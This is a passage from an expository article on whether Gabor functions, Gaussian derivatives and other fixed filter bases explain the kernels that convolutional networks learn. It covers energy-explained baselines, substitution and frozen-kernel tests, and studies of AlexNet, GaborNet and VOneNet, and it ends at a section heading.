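# Fixed multiscale filter bases as explanations of learned convolutional features

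## Convolutional filters, fixed bases and what counts as an explanation

A convolutional neural network analyses images by sliding small arrays of numbers, called kernels, over them. The numbers are weights, and they start at random values. During training, the network classifies examples from a collection such as ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories), and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the errors, without anyone specifying which pattern a kernel should end up with.

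Many trained kernels nevertheless look like functions that engineers and vision scientists wrote down decades earlier, such as striped patches, blurred edges, bars and blobs. Computer vision once relied on collections of such functions, called filter banks, which were designed from first principles and needed no training data. According to the textbook chapter *Filter Banks*, their performance was limited, but many of the designs can be considered precursors of learned architectures. If the resemblance is close enough, a few well-understood functions could replace thousands of unexplained weights.

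We can't tell whether a fixed filter basis explains learned kernels just by looking at pictures of them, because kernels are often tiny and almost any pattern on a 3×3 grid looks a bit like some edge or blob. We also need to specify what a layer computes with its kernels, which functions are candidates for the basis, and what a good match would have to achieve.

### Standard and depthwise layers

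A layer receives a stack of channels, each a two-dimensional map of numbers. For the first layer these are usually the red, green and blue values of the image; every later layer receives the channels that the layer before it produced. A kernel is the $k\times k$ array of weights that the layer slides over one input channel. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A standard layer has a separate kernel for every pair of input channel $i$ and output channel $j$:

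$$y_j(m,n)=\beta_j+\sum_{i=1}^{C_{\rm in}}\sum_{a,b} w_{ji}(a,b)\,x_i(m+a,\,n+b)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is a learned constant. The kernels $w_{j1},w_{j2},\dots$ that feed output channel $j$ together form one filter. Mathematicians flip the kernel before sliding it, but because the weights are learned, this changes only the order in which they are stored. After this sum, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

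A depthwise layer has only one kernel per channel and does not mix channels, so that in this case filter and kernel are the same thing. The mixing falls to a pointwise layer, a 1×1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of the channels at each position and does no spatial filtering:

$$z_i(m,n)=\sum_{a,b} w_i(a,b)\,x_i(m+a,\,n+b),\qquad y_j(m,n)=\sum_i p_{ji}\,z_i(m,n)$$

With $C$ input channels, $C$ output channels and $k \times k$ kernels, the standard layer needs $k^2C^2$ weights and the depthwise and pointwise pair needs $k^2C+C^2$. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) gives this count for networks of the ConvNeXt family. The first stage of one such network, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, has 96 channels and 7×7 kernels, so a standard layer would need 451,584 weights, while the pair needs 13,920.

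The saving reduces flexibility. Combining the two formulas gives $w_{ji}=p_{ji}w_i$, so the pair behaves like a standard layer in which all filters share one kernel on channel $i$ and differ only in the factor that multiplies it. This makes the kernels easier to explain. Inside a ConvNeXt block, the $C$ depthwise kernels do all the spatial filtering. A standard layer has $C^2$ kernels, and a single one may be only part of a pattern that appears once the layer has summed over its input channels.

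### Gabor functions, Gaussian derivatives and wavelets

A fixed basis is a set of functions $b_1,\dots,b_d$ chosen before training. Once these functions are sampled on the kernel's grid, one can describe a kernel as a weighted sum of them, $w\approx c_1b_1+\dots+c_db_d$, or define the kernel as such a sum from the start.

The Gabor function is the product of a sinusoid and a Gaussian window. In complex form, with frequency $(u_0,v_0)$ in radians per pixel and window width $\sigma$,

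$$\psi(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,e^{\,j(u_0x+v_0y)}$$

The real part, the cosine-phase Gabor function, has a stripe down the middle. The imaginary part, the sine-phase function, changes sign at the centre. Each responds to one orientation, a band of frequencies around $(u_0,v_0)$ and one phase. Dennis Gabor introduced the one-dimensional version in 1946 in his work on communication. As *From Fourier expansions to Gabor expansions* recounts, he proposed writing any signal as a sum of copies of one building block, shifted in time and in frequency. No function is better localised jointly in space and frequency. In 1985 John Daugman worked out the two-dimensional family and presented evidence that its members are good descriptions of the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, that is, the patterns of light and dark to which these cells respond.

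The second family starts from the Gaussian itself,

$$g(x,y;\sigma)=G(x)\,G(y),\qquad G(t)=\frac{e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale, in pixels of the layer's input grid. Its partial derivatives are polynomials times the same Gaussian:

$$g_x=-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\,g,\qquad g_{xx}=\frac{x^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\,g,\qquad g_{xy}=\frac{xy}{\sigma^4}\,g$$

The first derivative has a positive and a negative lobe and acts as a blurred edge detector. The second derivative $g_{xx}$ has a central strip between two flanks of opposite sign and detects bars. The sum $g_{xx}+g_{yy}$, the Laplacian of the Gaussian, is round and detects blobs.

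Unlike other edge-like shapes, these functions produce an output with an exact meaning. Koenderink and van Doorn (1987) showed in *Representation of local geometry in the visual system* that convolving an image with one of them yields the exact partial derivative of the blurred image, $g_x*f=\partial_x(g*f)$. Applying two in succession is equivalent to applying a single function of the same kind, with higher order and more blur (the variances $\sigma^2$ add). The set of all derivatives up to order $N$ at one scale is the $N$-jet, which has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ members: three for $N=1$, six for $N=2$ and ten for $N=3$.

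Richard Young proposed Gaussian derivatives as a model of biological receptive fields in 1987. Lindeberg (1997) reports in *Relations to biological vision* that Young's physiological studies found profiles in the mammalian retina and visual cortex that are modeled well by sums of Gaussian derivatives. Young (1991) later compared several models on new data, including Gabor functions, and judged the Gaussian derivative the simplest and most concise.

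Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives have each had a claim to be the right description of early vision, partly because they overlap. At low frequency $\sin(ux)\approx ux$, so the sine-phase Gabor function is close to a multiple of $g_x$. When the wavelength is $2\pi\sigma$, about six times the width of the window, a first derivative of the same width accounts for 96% of the Gabor function's summed squared values. At half that wavelength, where the Gabor function shows more than one pair of stripes, the share drops to 55%. A kernel with a single edge therefore gives little reason to prefer either family, and distinguishing them requires kernels with several stripes.

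The difference of Gaussians, $g(\sigma_1)-g(\sigma_2)$ with $\sigma_1<\sigma_2$, has a positive centre and a negative surround. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, take it from Wilson and Giese's 1977 work on human vision and point out that it approaches the Gaussian's second derivative as the two widths converge. In two dimensions this follows from the diffusion equation. The derivative of $g$ with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac12(g_{xx}+g_{yy})$, so for nearby widths the difference is close to $-\tfrac12(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)(g_{xx}+g_{yy})$. A difference of Gaussians with nearby widths is therefore approximately in the 2-jet already and adds almost nothing to it. Marr and Hildreth also give the classic reason for working at several scales, which is that brightness in natural images changes over a wide range of distances and no single filter is optimal for all of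 them.

A wavelet is a localised, oscillating function with zero mean, used in scaled and rotated copies. A wavelet family shrinks the window in proportion to the wavelength, so every member has the same number of stripes, whereas Gabor's original expansion used the same window at all frequencies. Gaussian derivatives of order one and above are wavelets because they have zero mean. The plain Gaussian is not a wavelet, and the cosine-phase Gabor function is one only approximately. The integral of this Gabor function is $e^{-\sigma^2(u_0^2+v_0^2)/2}$ times that of its window, which is 61% when $\sigma$ times the frequency equals 1 and 1% when it equals 3. The Morlet wavelet subtracts just enough of the Gaussian window to make the mean zero. Scattering networks, which use fixed wavelets instead of learned kernels, typically use the Morlet wavelet.

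### Steering an edge detector with two functions

Edges come in all orientations, and a basis that needed a separate function for each would be long. Gaussian derivatives avoid this. Rotating $g_x$ by an angle $\varphi$ replaces $x$ by $x\cos\varphi+y\sin\varphi$ and leaves the round Gaussian as it was, so the derivative in direction $\varphi$ is

$$\partial_\varphi g=\cos\varphi\; g_x+\sin\varphi\; g_y$$

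Two fixed functions thus give an edge detector in any direction. At 30 degrees, for example, one takes 0.87 of the horizontal derivative and 0.5 of the vertical one. For second derivatives three functions do the same job:

$$\partial_{\varphi\varphi}g=\cos^2\!\varphi\;g_{xx}+2\cos\varphi\sin\varphi\;g_{xy}+\sin^2\!\varphi\;g_{yy}$$

Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, named this property and built a general architecture on it. The number of functions needed depends on how sharply the pattern varies with angle. In polar coordinates, $g_x$ is the cosine of the angle times a function of radius. The cosine is a sum of two complex exponentials, so $g_x$ needs two functions; a derivative of order $N$ needs $N+1$. A Gabor function contains infinitely many angular frequencies, so no finite set of functions steers it exactly. Steering still works after sampling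 because the weighted sum of the sampled functions equals the samples of the weighted sum, as noted in *Filter Banks*. Two functions are no longer enough, however, if the Gaussian has different widths along $x$ and $y$.

Steerability means that a weighted sum of horizontal and vertical edge kernels can produce an edge kernel at any orientation. In a standard layer, a learned kernel can itself be such a sum on one channel. Lindeberg and colleagues note that in a depthwise layer, however, the two edge kernels act on different channels and the pointwise layer adds the results, so the steering formula at best describes the population of kernels. It holds for an individual output only if the two channels carry much the same map.

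### Three tests of the claim that a basis explains the filters

Researchers have compared learned kernels with fixed functions in three main ways, and a basis that does well on one comparison can do badly on another.

The simplest is energy explained, the share of a kernel's squared weights that its best approximation in the basis reproduces. Write the kernel as a vector $w$ of $k^2$ numbers and put the sampled basis functions into the columns of a matrix $B$ (if some of them depend on the others, drop those). Least squares then gives

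$$E(w)=\frac{\|Pw\|^2}{\|w\|^2},\qquad P=B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}$$

A high value means that the kernel and its approximation look alike. The part that the approximation misses may still matter to the network, because energy in the weights is a poor guide to importance. For example, a 7×7 edge kernel might have 2% of its energy in a small constant added to all 49 weights. First derivatives would reproduce the other 98% but lose the kernel's entire response to a patch of uniform brightness, which is about a seventh of the largest response that any patch of equal energy could produce. Large parts of most photographs are nearly uniform, so the missing 2% could shift the output almost everywhere.

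The substitution test addresses this directly by replacing a trained network's kernels with their approximations, leaving every other weight unchanged, and measuring accuracy. Lindeberg and colleagues used eight idealised kernels, mostly Gaussian derivatives in discrete form. They modelled these on the "master key filters", eight kernels that Babaiee and colleagues had found could replace the thousands in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They replaced each learned kernel with the closest of the eight idealised ones, adjusted by a fitted scale and offset. Accuracy on ImageNet was 65.7%, against 82.8% for the original network. Chance is 0.1%, so most of the function survived, and the 17-point loss measures what the approximation left out. The experiment also shows that the first two tests can favour different approximations. Fitting the eight models by least squares, the criterion behind energy explained,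 gave 62.3% or 63.8% accuracy depending on the variant, while matching the spatial spread of the kernels gave the 65.7%.

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because the other weights were tuned to the old kernels and were not retrained, and small errors pass through 18 blocks. A good result is also ambiguous, because the approximations take information from the learned kernels, in this case two fitted numbers and a choice among eight shapes for each set of 49 weights. A good result also doesn't single out one basis. To do that, one would want to run the same substitution with a rival basis of equal size and see it do worse.

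In frozen-kernel training, the kernels are set to the fixed functions before training begins, and only the other weights are trained. With the same eight idealised kernels, frozen for 300 passes through the training images, Lindeberg and colleagues reached 82.5%, a quarter of a point below the ordinary network and well above the 65.7% from substitution. The kernels differ little between the two experiments, but in frozen-kernel training the remaining weights could adapt to them.

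This result shows that a network restricted to these kernels can classify photographs about as well as one that learns its own, but not that an ordinary trained network uses them. Pointwise layers hold most of the weights in such a network and might compensate for quite poor kernels, so experiments with frozen random kernels are the natural control. Although the kernels were frozen from the start, the run still depended partly on learned kernels. Lindeberg and colleagues copied the assignment of the eight shapes to channels from a fully trained network, and they initialized the other weights from a pretrained model.

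In a less strict variant, the basis is fixed but its coefficients are learned during training. Lindeberg (2020), in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, builds every layer from weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives up to order two. He wanted the network to recognise objects at sizes absent from its training data, so his reasons for choosing the basis do not depend on what other networks learn. Like frozen-kernel training, such a network can provide evidence that the basis is sufficient, but not that freely trained networks learn kernels of this form.

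### How well a random kernel scores

Energy explained has a further weakness, which is that a large enough basis explains anything. Take three short vectors, a smoothing, a first difference and a second difference:

$$s=(1,2,1)/4,\qquad d_1=(-1,0,1)/2,\qquad d_2=(1,-2,1)$$

These are standard discrete stand-ins for a Gaussian and its first two derivatives. Multiplying one of them along the rows by one of them along the columns gives nine possible 3×3 kernels. The product of $d_1$ and $s$, for instance, is the Sobel edge detector up to a factor. But $s$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are linearly independent, so the nine products are too, and they span the whole nine-dimensional space of 3×3 kernels. All nine together can therefore fit any kernel perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't explain what a kernel does. For example, a kernel whose only nonzero weight is in one corner detects no edge and merely shifts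 the image by a pixel diagonally. Yet $(0,0,1)=s+d_1+\tfrac14 d_2$, and multiplying this expression for the rows by the same one for the columns gives the corner kernel exactly, as a weighted sum of nine "Gaussian derivatives".

Dropping the three products of order three and four leaves six, which form a discrete 2-jet. A fit can then fail, but not by much. The corner kernel has 56% of its energy in the span of these six, and the kernel with a single weight in the centre, which copies its input unchanged, has 89%.

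The average for random kernels is easy to derive. If the $k^2$ weights are independent normal variables with zero mean and equal variance, the kernel points in every direction of the $k^2$-dimensional space with equal probability, and a subspace of dimension $d$ captures on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,[E(w)]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}P}{k^2}=\frac{d}{k^2}$$

On average, a random kernel has 6/9, or 67%, of its energy in the 2-jet on a 3×3 grid, and 6/49, or 12%, on a 7×7 grid. Individual kernels vary around these averages, widely when the grid is small. About one random 3×3 kernel in eight has more than 90% of its energy in the 2-jet, while only about one random 7×7 kernel in 40,000 has more than 50%. A score that is unremarkable in a network with 3×3 kernels can therefore be strong evidence in ConvNeXt, whose kernels are 7×7.

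Adding scales enlarges the basis, so it must capture a larger share of a learned kernel's energy to count as an explanation. The table gives the average share of a random kernel's energy that each of several bases captures.

| Basis | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 11×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-jet (3 functions) | 33% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 2-jet (6 functions) | 67% | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| 3-jet (10 functions) | 89% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
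| 2-jet at two scales (12 functions) | 100% | 48% | 24% | 10% |
| 2-jet at three scales (18 functions) | 100% | 72% | 37% | 15% |

On the 3×3 grid, $x$ takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, so $x^3$ equals $x$ and the ten functions of the 3-jet span only eight of the nine dimensions. The 2-jet at two scales spans all nine. A multiscale basis of Gaussian derivatives can therefore fit any 3×3 kernel exactly, so a high value for energy explained is not evidence that the basis explains learned kernels of that size.

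The formula $d/k^2$ applies to weighted sums of a fixed list of filters, and other fitting rules need their own baselines. For example, picking the best of eight shapes and fitting a scale and an offset gives an average of at most about 9% for a random 7×7 kernel. A Gabor fit has around eight adjustable numbers (two for position, two for the widths of the window, and one each for frequency, orientation, phase and amplitude). Most of these enter nonlinearly, so the baseline can only be found by running the same fit on random kernels. A close fit with eight adjustable numbers is informative for an 11×11 kernel, which has 121 weights, but hardly informative for a 3×3 kernel, which has nine.

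Independent random weights are a weak baseline. If training produces smooth kernels, any basis of smooth functions will score well above $d/k^2$, whether or not its functions are the right ones. A stricter test compares the learned kernels with random kernels that have the same average frequency content, or compares the Gaussian derivatives with the same number of other smooth functions, such as the lowest-frequency cosines on the grid.

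## First-layer filters and the Gabor function

The first layer's kernels slide over the image, so one can display each filter as a small colour picture and compare it with functions of position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows these pictures for AlexNet, which lowered the best published error rate on ImageNet's 1,000 categories from 45.7% to 37.5%. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with one 11×11 kernel for red, one for green and one for blue, and moves them over the image in steps (strides) of four pixels. The layer has 34,848 weights, 0.06% of the network's 60 million. After training, many filters had stripes of a definite orientation and frequency, and others were coloured blobs.

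Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each, and the second-layer filters took input only from first-layer filters on the same processor. In every run, regardless of the random starting weights, one processor developed filters that were largely insensitive to colour and the other developed filters that depended on it. This wiring can explain why the two kinds separated, but both kinds also appear without it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes both colour-opponent filters and Gabor-like edge detectors among the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a later network with an undivided first layer.

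AlexNet's long stride and large kernels affected its first-layer filters. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), noticed that the filters covered very high and very low frequencies with little in between, and that some were "dead". They reduced the kernels to 7×7 and the stride to two pixels, and got more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones. Many later networks kept this kernel size and stride, including ResNet-34 and InceptionV1. InceptionV1's first layer has 28 Gabor filters, according to *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020). Newer depthwise networks begin with a standard layer that cuts the image into patches, and Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), report Gabor-like filters there too.

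### Fitting a Gabor function to one filter

An AlexNet filter has 363 weights, but a Gabor function gives only one number per position, so the fit starts by separating colour from position. Put the weights into a matrix with three rows (the colours) and 121 columns (the positions), and look for three colour weights $a_c$ and one spatial pattern $p$ such that

$$w_c(x,y)\approx a_c\,p(x,y),\qquad c\in\{\text{red, green, blue}\}$$

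The singular value decomposition of the matrix gives the best such product in the least-squares sense and the share of the filter's energy that this product retains. A black-and-white edge detector has roughly equal colour weights, while a red–green opponent filter has weights near $(1,-1,0)$. Averaging the three kernels is simpler, but it would reduce the opponent filter nearly to zero.

The next step is to approximate $p$ by a Gabor function that can sit anywhere on the grid and have any orientation:

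$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The eight adjustable numbers are the position $(x_0,y_0)$, the two widths, the orientation $\theta$, the frequency $f$ in cycles per pixel, the phase $\varphi$ and the amplitude $A$. Some researchers add a constant as a ninth.

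The search needs sensible starting values. The strongest component of the Fourier transform of $p$ gives first guesses for the frequency $f$ and angle $\theta$ of the stripes. If that component has two cycles across the width of the kernel and one across the height, then $f=\sqrt5/11\approx0.20$, a wavelength of about five pixels, and $\theta$ is 27 degrees. The centre and spread of the squared weights give starting values for the position and the widths.

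An optimiser then adjusts the eight parameters to minimise the summed squared difference between $p$ and $G$. Amplitude and phase can be solved for exactly once the other six are fixed, because $A\cos(2\pi fx'+\varphi)$ is a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine. The search over those six can still end at a poor local optimum, so it is worth repeating from several starting points. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* fits all eight with a general-purpose search method, calls the procedure "not very reliable" and discards some poorly fitted filters.

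What remains is the residual, usually expressed as a share of the pattern's energy:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{x,y}\,(p-G)^2}{\sum_{x,y}\,p^2}$$

At the optimum, $1-R$ is the fraction of energy the fit explains, here for the spatial pattern alone. Many papers instead report the correlation between filter and fit, which makes the fit look better. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained.

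A Gabor function can fit a filter with a small residual even when the filter's weights do not determine all of its parameters well. If the filter is a single edge, the fitted function is nearly a first Gaussian derivative, which has no frequency parameter. The weights then determine only the product of amplitude and frequency, so doubling one and halving the other barely changes the residual.

### How good the published fits are

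The closest Gabor fits come from models that learn from unlabeled image patches. In *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, a Gabor function with nine parameters fits 398 of 400 units with a residual below 10%. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) shows example filters from another such model, with residuals that are barely visible next to the filters.

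Filters from a trained classifier are less regular. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a network with 64 filters of size 7×7 on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Some of the filters had complex shapes that resembled neither a Gabor function nor a Gaussian. Bertoni and colleagues kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their fitted Gabor functions. The mean correlation for these was 92.61%, so the Gabor functions accounted for at least 86% of the variance on average. The journal version reports a mean correlation of 89.14%, which lowers that minimum to 79%.

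The 92.61% figure excludes a quarter of the layer, and the network's design also favoured the Gabor function. The images were grey, so the network could not learn colour filters. Bertoni and colleagues had also put a layer with a single 11×11 filter in front, which training turned into a round centre-surround filter that correlated 93.67% with the Laplacian of a Gaussian. When they removed this layer, Gaussian-like filters appeared among the Gabor-like ones. The Gabor function therefore did well partly because a filter from the other family had already processed the image.

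They did not fit Gabor functions to random kernels, but a rough baseline is easy to calculate. If every parameter except amplitude and phase is fixed, the remaining sine and cosine span two dimensions. The chance that they capture more than a share $t$ of a random $k\times k$ kernel's energy is $(1-t)^{(k^2-2)/2}$, or about one in 12 million for a 7×7 kernel and $t=0.5$. Even a search through 100,000 combinations of the other six parameters would reach 50% for fewer than one random kernel in a hundred, so an average of 86% is far beyond chance.

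VGG16's first-layer kernels are 3×3, too small for a close Gabor fit to be informative. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) fits Gabor-like functions to every layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and suggests kernel size as one reason the errors differ between the networks. The paper measures fit by root-mean-square error, which depends on the weights' magnitude as well as their shape, so comparisons across layers need weights of equal magnitude.

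*Inhibition benefits neural system identification* fits a Gaussian, a difference of Gaussians and a Gabor function to each 9×9 first-layer kernel of networks that predict neural responses, then selects the best fit. This avoids assuming that every good filter is a Gabor function.

Recent measurements on small images are less favourable. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 by four learning rules with an untrained one. It scores Gabor-likeness as the peak of a filter's frequency spectrum divided by the mean, because a striped filter concentrates its energy at one frequency. Ordinary training gave 1.99 and random weights 1.73, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.45. The study describes the filters in all five networks, including the untrained one, as colour-opponent patches. If that description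 also fits random weights, we can't use it to infer what training did.

### Sparse coding and independent components

Labels are not necessary for such filters to arise. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Olshausen and Field wrote each patch $I$ of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned functions $\phi_i$ and minimised

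$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The penalty $S$, for example $|a_i|$, is lower for a few large coefficients than for many moderate ones. The learned functions became localised, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies, like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, although nothing in the formula is specific to edges or Gabor functions.

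Bell and Sejnowski found similar filters a year later, in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997), by looking for filters whose responses to natural images are statistically independent. One way to do this independent component analysis (ICA) is to search for the direction $w$ in which the responses $s=w\cdot x$ are least Gaussian. For responses with zero mean and unit variance, a common measure is the excess kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[s^4]-3$, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Most places in a photograph are smooth and a few contain an edge, so a small oriented filter responds weakly almost everywhere and strongly in a few places. Its responses therefore have high excess kurtosis.

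ICA first rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the images were Gaussian noise with the covariance of real photographs, every direction would then have zero excess kurtosis, and ICA could not distinguish between them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for directions of maximal variance, uses only the covariance. Image patches have nearly the same statistics at every position in an image, so their principal components are waves that extend over the whole patch. The localised shape of Gabor-like filters must therefore come from structure that the covariance does not capture.

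Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, connected this explanation to convolutional networks. ICA on 100,000 patches of ImageNet photographs gave filters similar to those in AlexNet's first layer, while PCA gave extended waves. They also tracked the first-layer filters of three networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the filters' responses started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor shapes appeared during the rise and sharpened afterwards. This timing is consistent with training finding the same structure as ICA, but it would look the same if the networks learned edges because they help distinguish the categories, and high kurtosis were a by-product.

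Some first-layer filters do not behave like sparse edge detectors. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) examines how the 64 first-layer filters in its version of AlexNet respond to satellite, everyday and medical images. For each collection, it excludes filters with clearly skewed responses because the sparse distributions it tests are symmetric around zero.

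Both theories predict filters that are localised, oriented and selective for frequency, but functions other than the Gabor also have these properties. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) tests the Gabor form itself by restricting a learned image code to Gabor functions and fitting the distribution of their parameters to natural images. The adapted functions reconstructed images much better than Gabor functions with uniformly sampled parameters, and learning them took about a tenth of the computation needed for unrestricted functions. They still performed worse than the unrestricted functions, so departures from the Gabor shape were of some use for representing images.

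### Reusing and replacing the first layer

If first-layer filters reflect natural images more than a particular set of labels, they should transfer between tasks. Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split the ImageNet categories into two random halves, trained a network on one, copied its first layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Copying the first one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, whereas later layers transferred less well. Frozen random filters did worse, even in only the first one or two layers. The shape of the first-layer filters therefore matters, though the experiment does not show whether Gabor functions would work as well as the copied filters.

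Several groups have built the Gabor function into the first layer. In *GaborNet*, Alekseev and Bobe (2019) required every first-layer kernel to be a Gabor function with a round window and let training adjust its frequency, orientation, phase and width. Training starts from a standard bank with eight orientations and five wavelengths between 4 and 16 pixels. The longest wavelength exceeds the width of an 11×11 kernel, so the kernel holds less than a full cycle and can act as a broad blob. Alekseev and Bobe compared each network with an ordinary version on pictures of dogs and cats, facial expressions (AffectNet) and, using AlexNet, ImageNet.

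| Data | Passes through the training images | Ordinary first layer | Gabor first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 10 | 61.6% | 67.9% |
| Dogs and cats | 90 | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| AffectNet, 5 emotions | 10 | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| AffectNet, 5 emotions | 45 | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 25 | 47.4% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet | 90 | 56.7% | 56.0% |

The advantage was largest on the smallest collection, 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats, and had disappeared by the end of training on ImageNet. Alekseev and Bobe suggest that a Gabor layer helps less when images contain fewer Gabor-like features. That is hard to reconcile with AlexNet, which learns such filters from ImageNet without being constrained to. A simpler explanation is that 1.3 million photographs are enough to learn good filters from scratch, while training on a small collection benefits from starting with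 Gabor filters. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.7-point deficit on ImageNet may be noise. Either way, restricting AlexNet's first-layer filters to Gabor functions reduces accuracy little or not at all. The Gabor parameters were still adjusted during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fixed bank would perform.

*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) provides similar evidence about depth. Filtering the images with Gabor functions beforehand appeared to help AlexNet more than ResNet-18, which has more layers. In one condition, filtering did not significantly change ResNet-18's final accuracy, but a simple classifier applied to the output of each block reached its best accuracy at an earlier block than it did without filtering. The Gabor functions seem to have replaced some of the processing that the network's first blocks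 would otherwise have learned.

Constraining kernels to the Gabor family doesn't always produce stripes. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) trains networks with Gabor first layers to withstand perturbed images. In a small digit-recognition network with an added penalty on the layer, every kernel shrank to a single nonzero weight. Such a kernel is a Gabor function with a very narrow window, and applying it only multiplies the image by a constant.

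Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which begins with a fixed bank of Gabor filters, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020). They drew the filter parameters from distributions measured in macaque primary visual cortex (V1), passed the outputs through simple models of cortical cells, added random noise resembling that of neurons, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 behind this front end, accuracy rose from 16% to 51% under adversarial attacks (small changes to the image computed to cause errors) and from 39% to 40% on images with common corruptions such as blur, but fell from 76% to 72% on clean images.

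The front end gave a large gain against deliberate attacks and almost none against ordinary image corruption. It is unclear from these totals how much the Gabor functions contributed, because the ordinary ResNet-50 also lacked the cell models and the noise. Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that all the components contributed to robustness together. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions in CNNs* (2021), Baidya and colleagues reported that different versions of the front end help with different corruptions, and that combining several networks improves robustness in all corruption categories.

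VOneNet was motivated partly by an observation that networks with more V1-like responses also resist attacks better. Gabor-like responses do not guarantee a closer match to V1, however. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks with V1 by checking whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. By the same method, the early stage of ResNet-50 was about ten times as similar to a Gabor model as an untrained network was, but it matched V1 less well than the untrained network did. All the matches to V1 were weak, and ResNet-50's correlation was between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on image resolution.

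### Colour, blobs and inactive filters

A Gabor function describes how a filter varies over space but not how it weights red, green and blue. *The Shape of Events* describes filters of ResNet-34 that divide smoothly into two nearly complementary colours. Spatially, such a filter is a blurred edge, which a Gabor function or a first Gaussian derivative fits well, but neither function describes the opponent colour weights that the network has also learned. These weights are common enough to show in the average over the layer, where the study's measure of correlation between the colour kernels is 0.549, compared with 1 for filters that treat the three colours alike.

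A Gabor function can imitate a blob only if its frequency is nearly zero, which reduces it to a plain Gaussian. Gaussian derivatives suit blobs better because the 2-jet includes the Gaussian itself. Using the six functions of the 2-jet separately for each colour gives 18 functions to represent the 363 weights of an AlexNet filter. These 18 functions can describe blobs and single edges in any combination of colours, including filters whose red and green kernels have different shapes. But they do poorly on filters with several stripes, which the Gabor function models better. A short basis for the whole layer would need functions from both families.

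The blobs are too active to ignore. *Convergent Learning* (2015) ranks the first-layer filters of four networks by average output and finds that the most and least active differ by one or two orders of magnitude. In one network the most active filters were patches of constant colour, black and blue, although this was not consistent across the four. Counting well-fitted filters gives them all equal weight, so it can overstate how much of the layer's output a Gabor model covers. Conversely, a bad fit to a filter that is barely active may have little effect on the network.

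The balance between stripes and colours also depends on the training method. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels. Their method, DeepCluster, alternates between clustering the network's outputs and training the network to predict each image's cluster. On raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour. The photographs and kernel size were much the same as in the original AlexNet, so neither is enough to produce a layer of oriented filters.

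Caron and colleagues obtained edge detectors after putting the images through a fixed transformation based on Sobel filters, which removes colour and raises local contrast. The learned detectors therefore operated on images in which a fixed filter had already done part of the edge detection.

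## InceptionV1: from Gabor units to curve detectors

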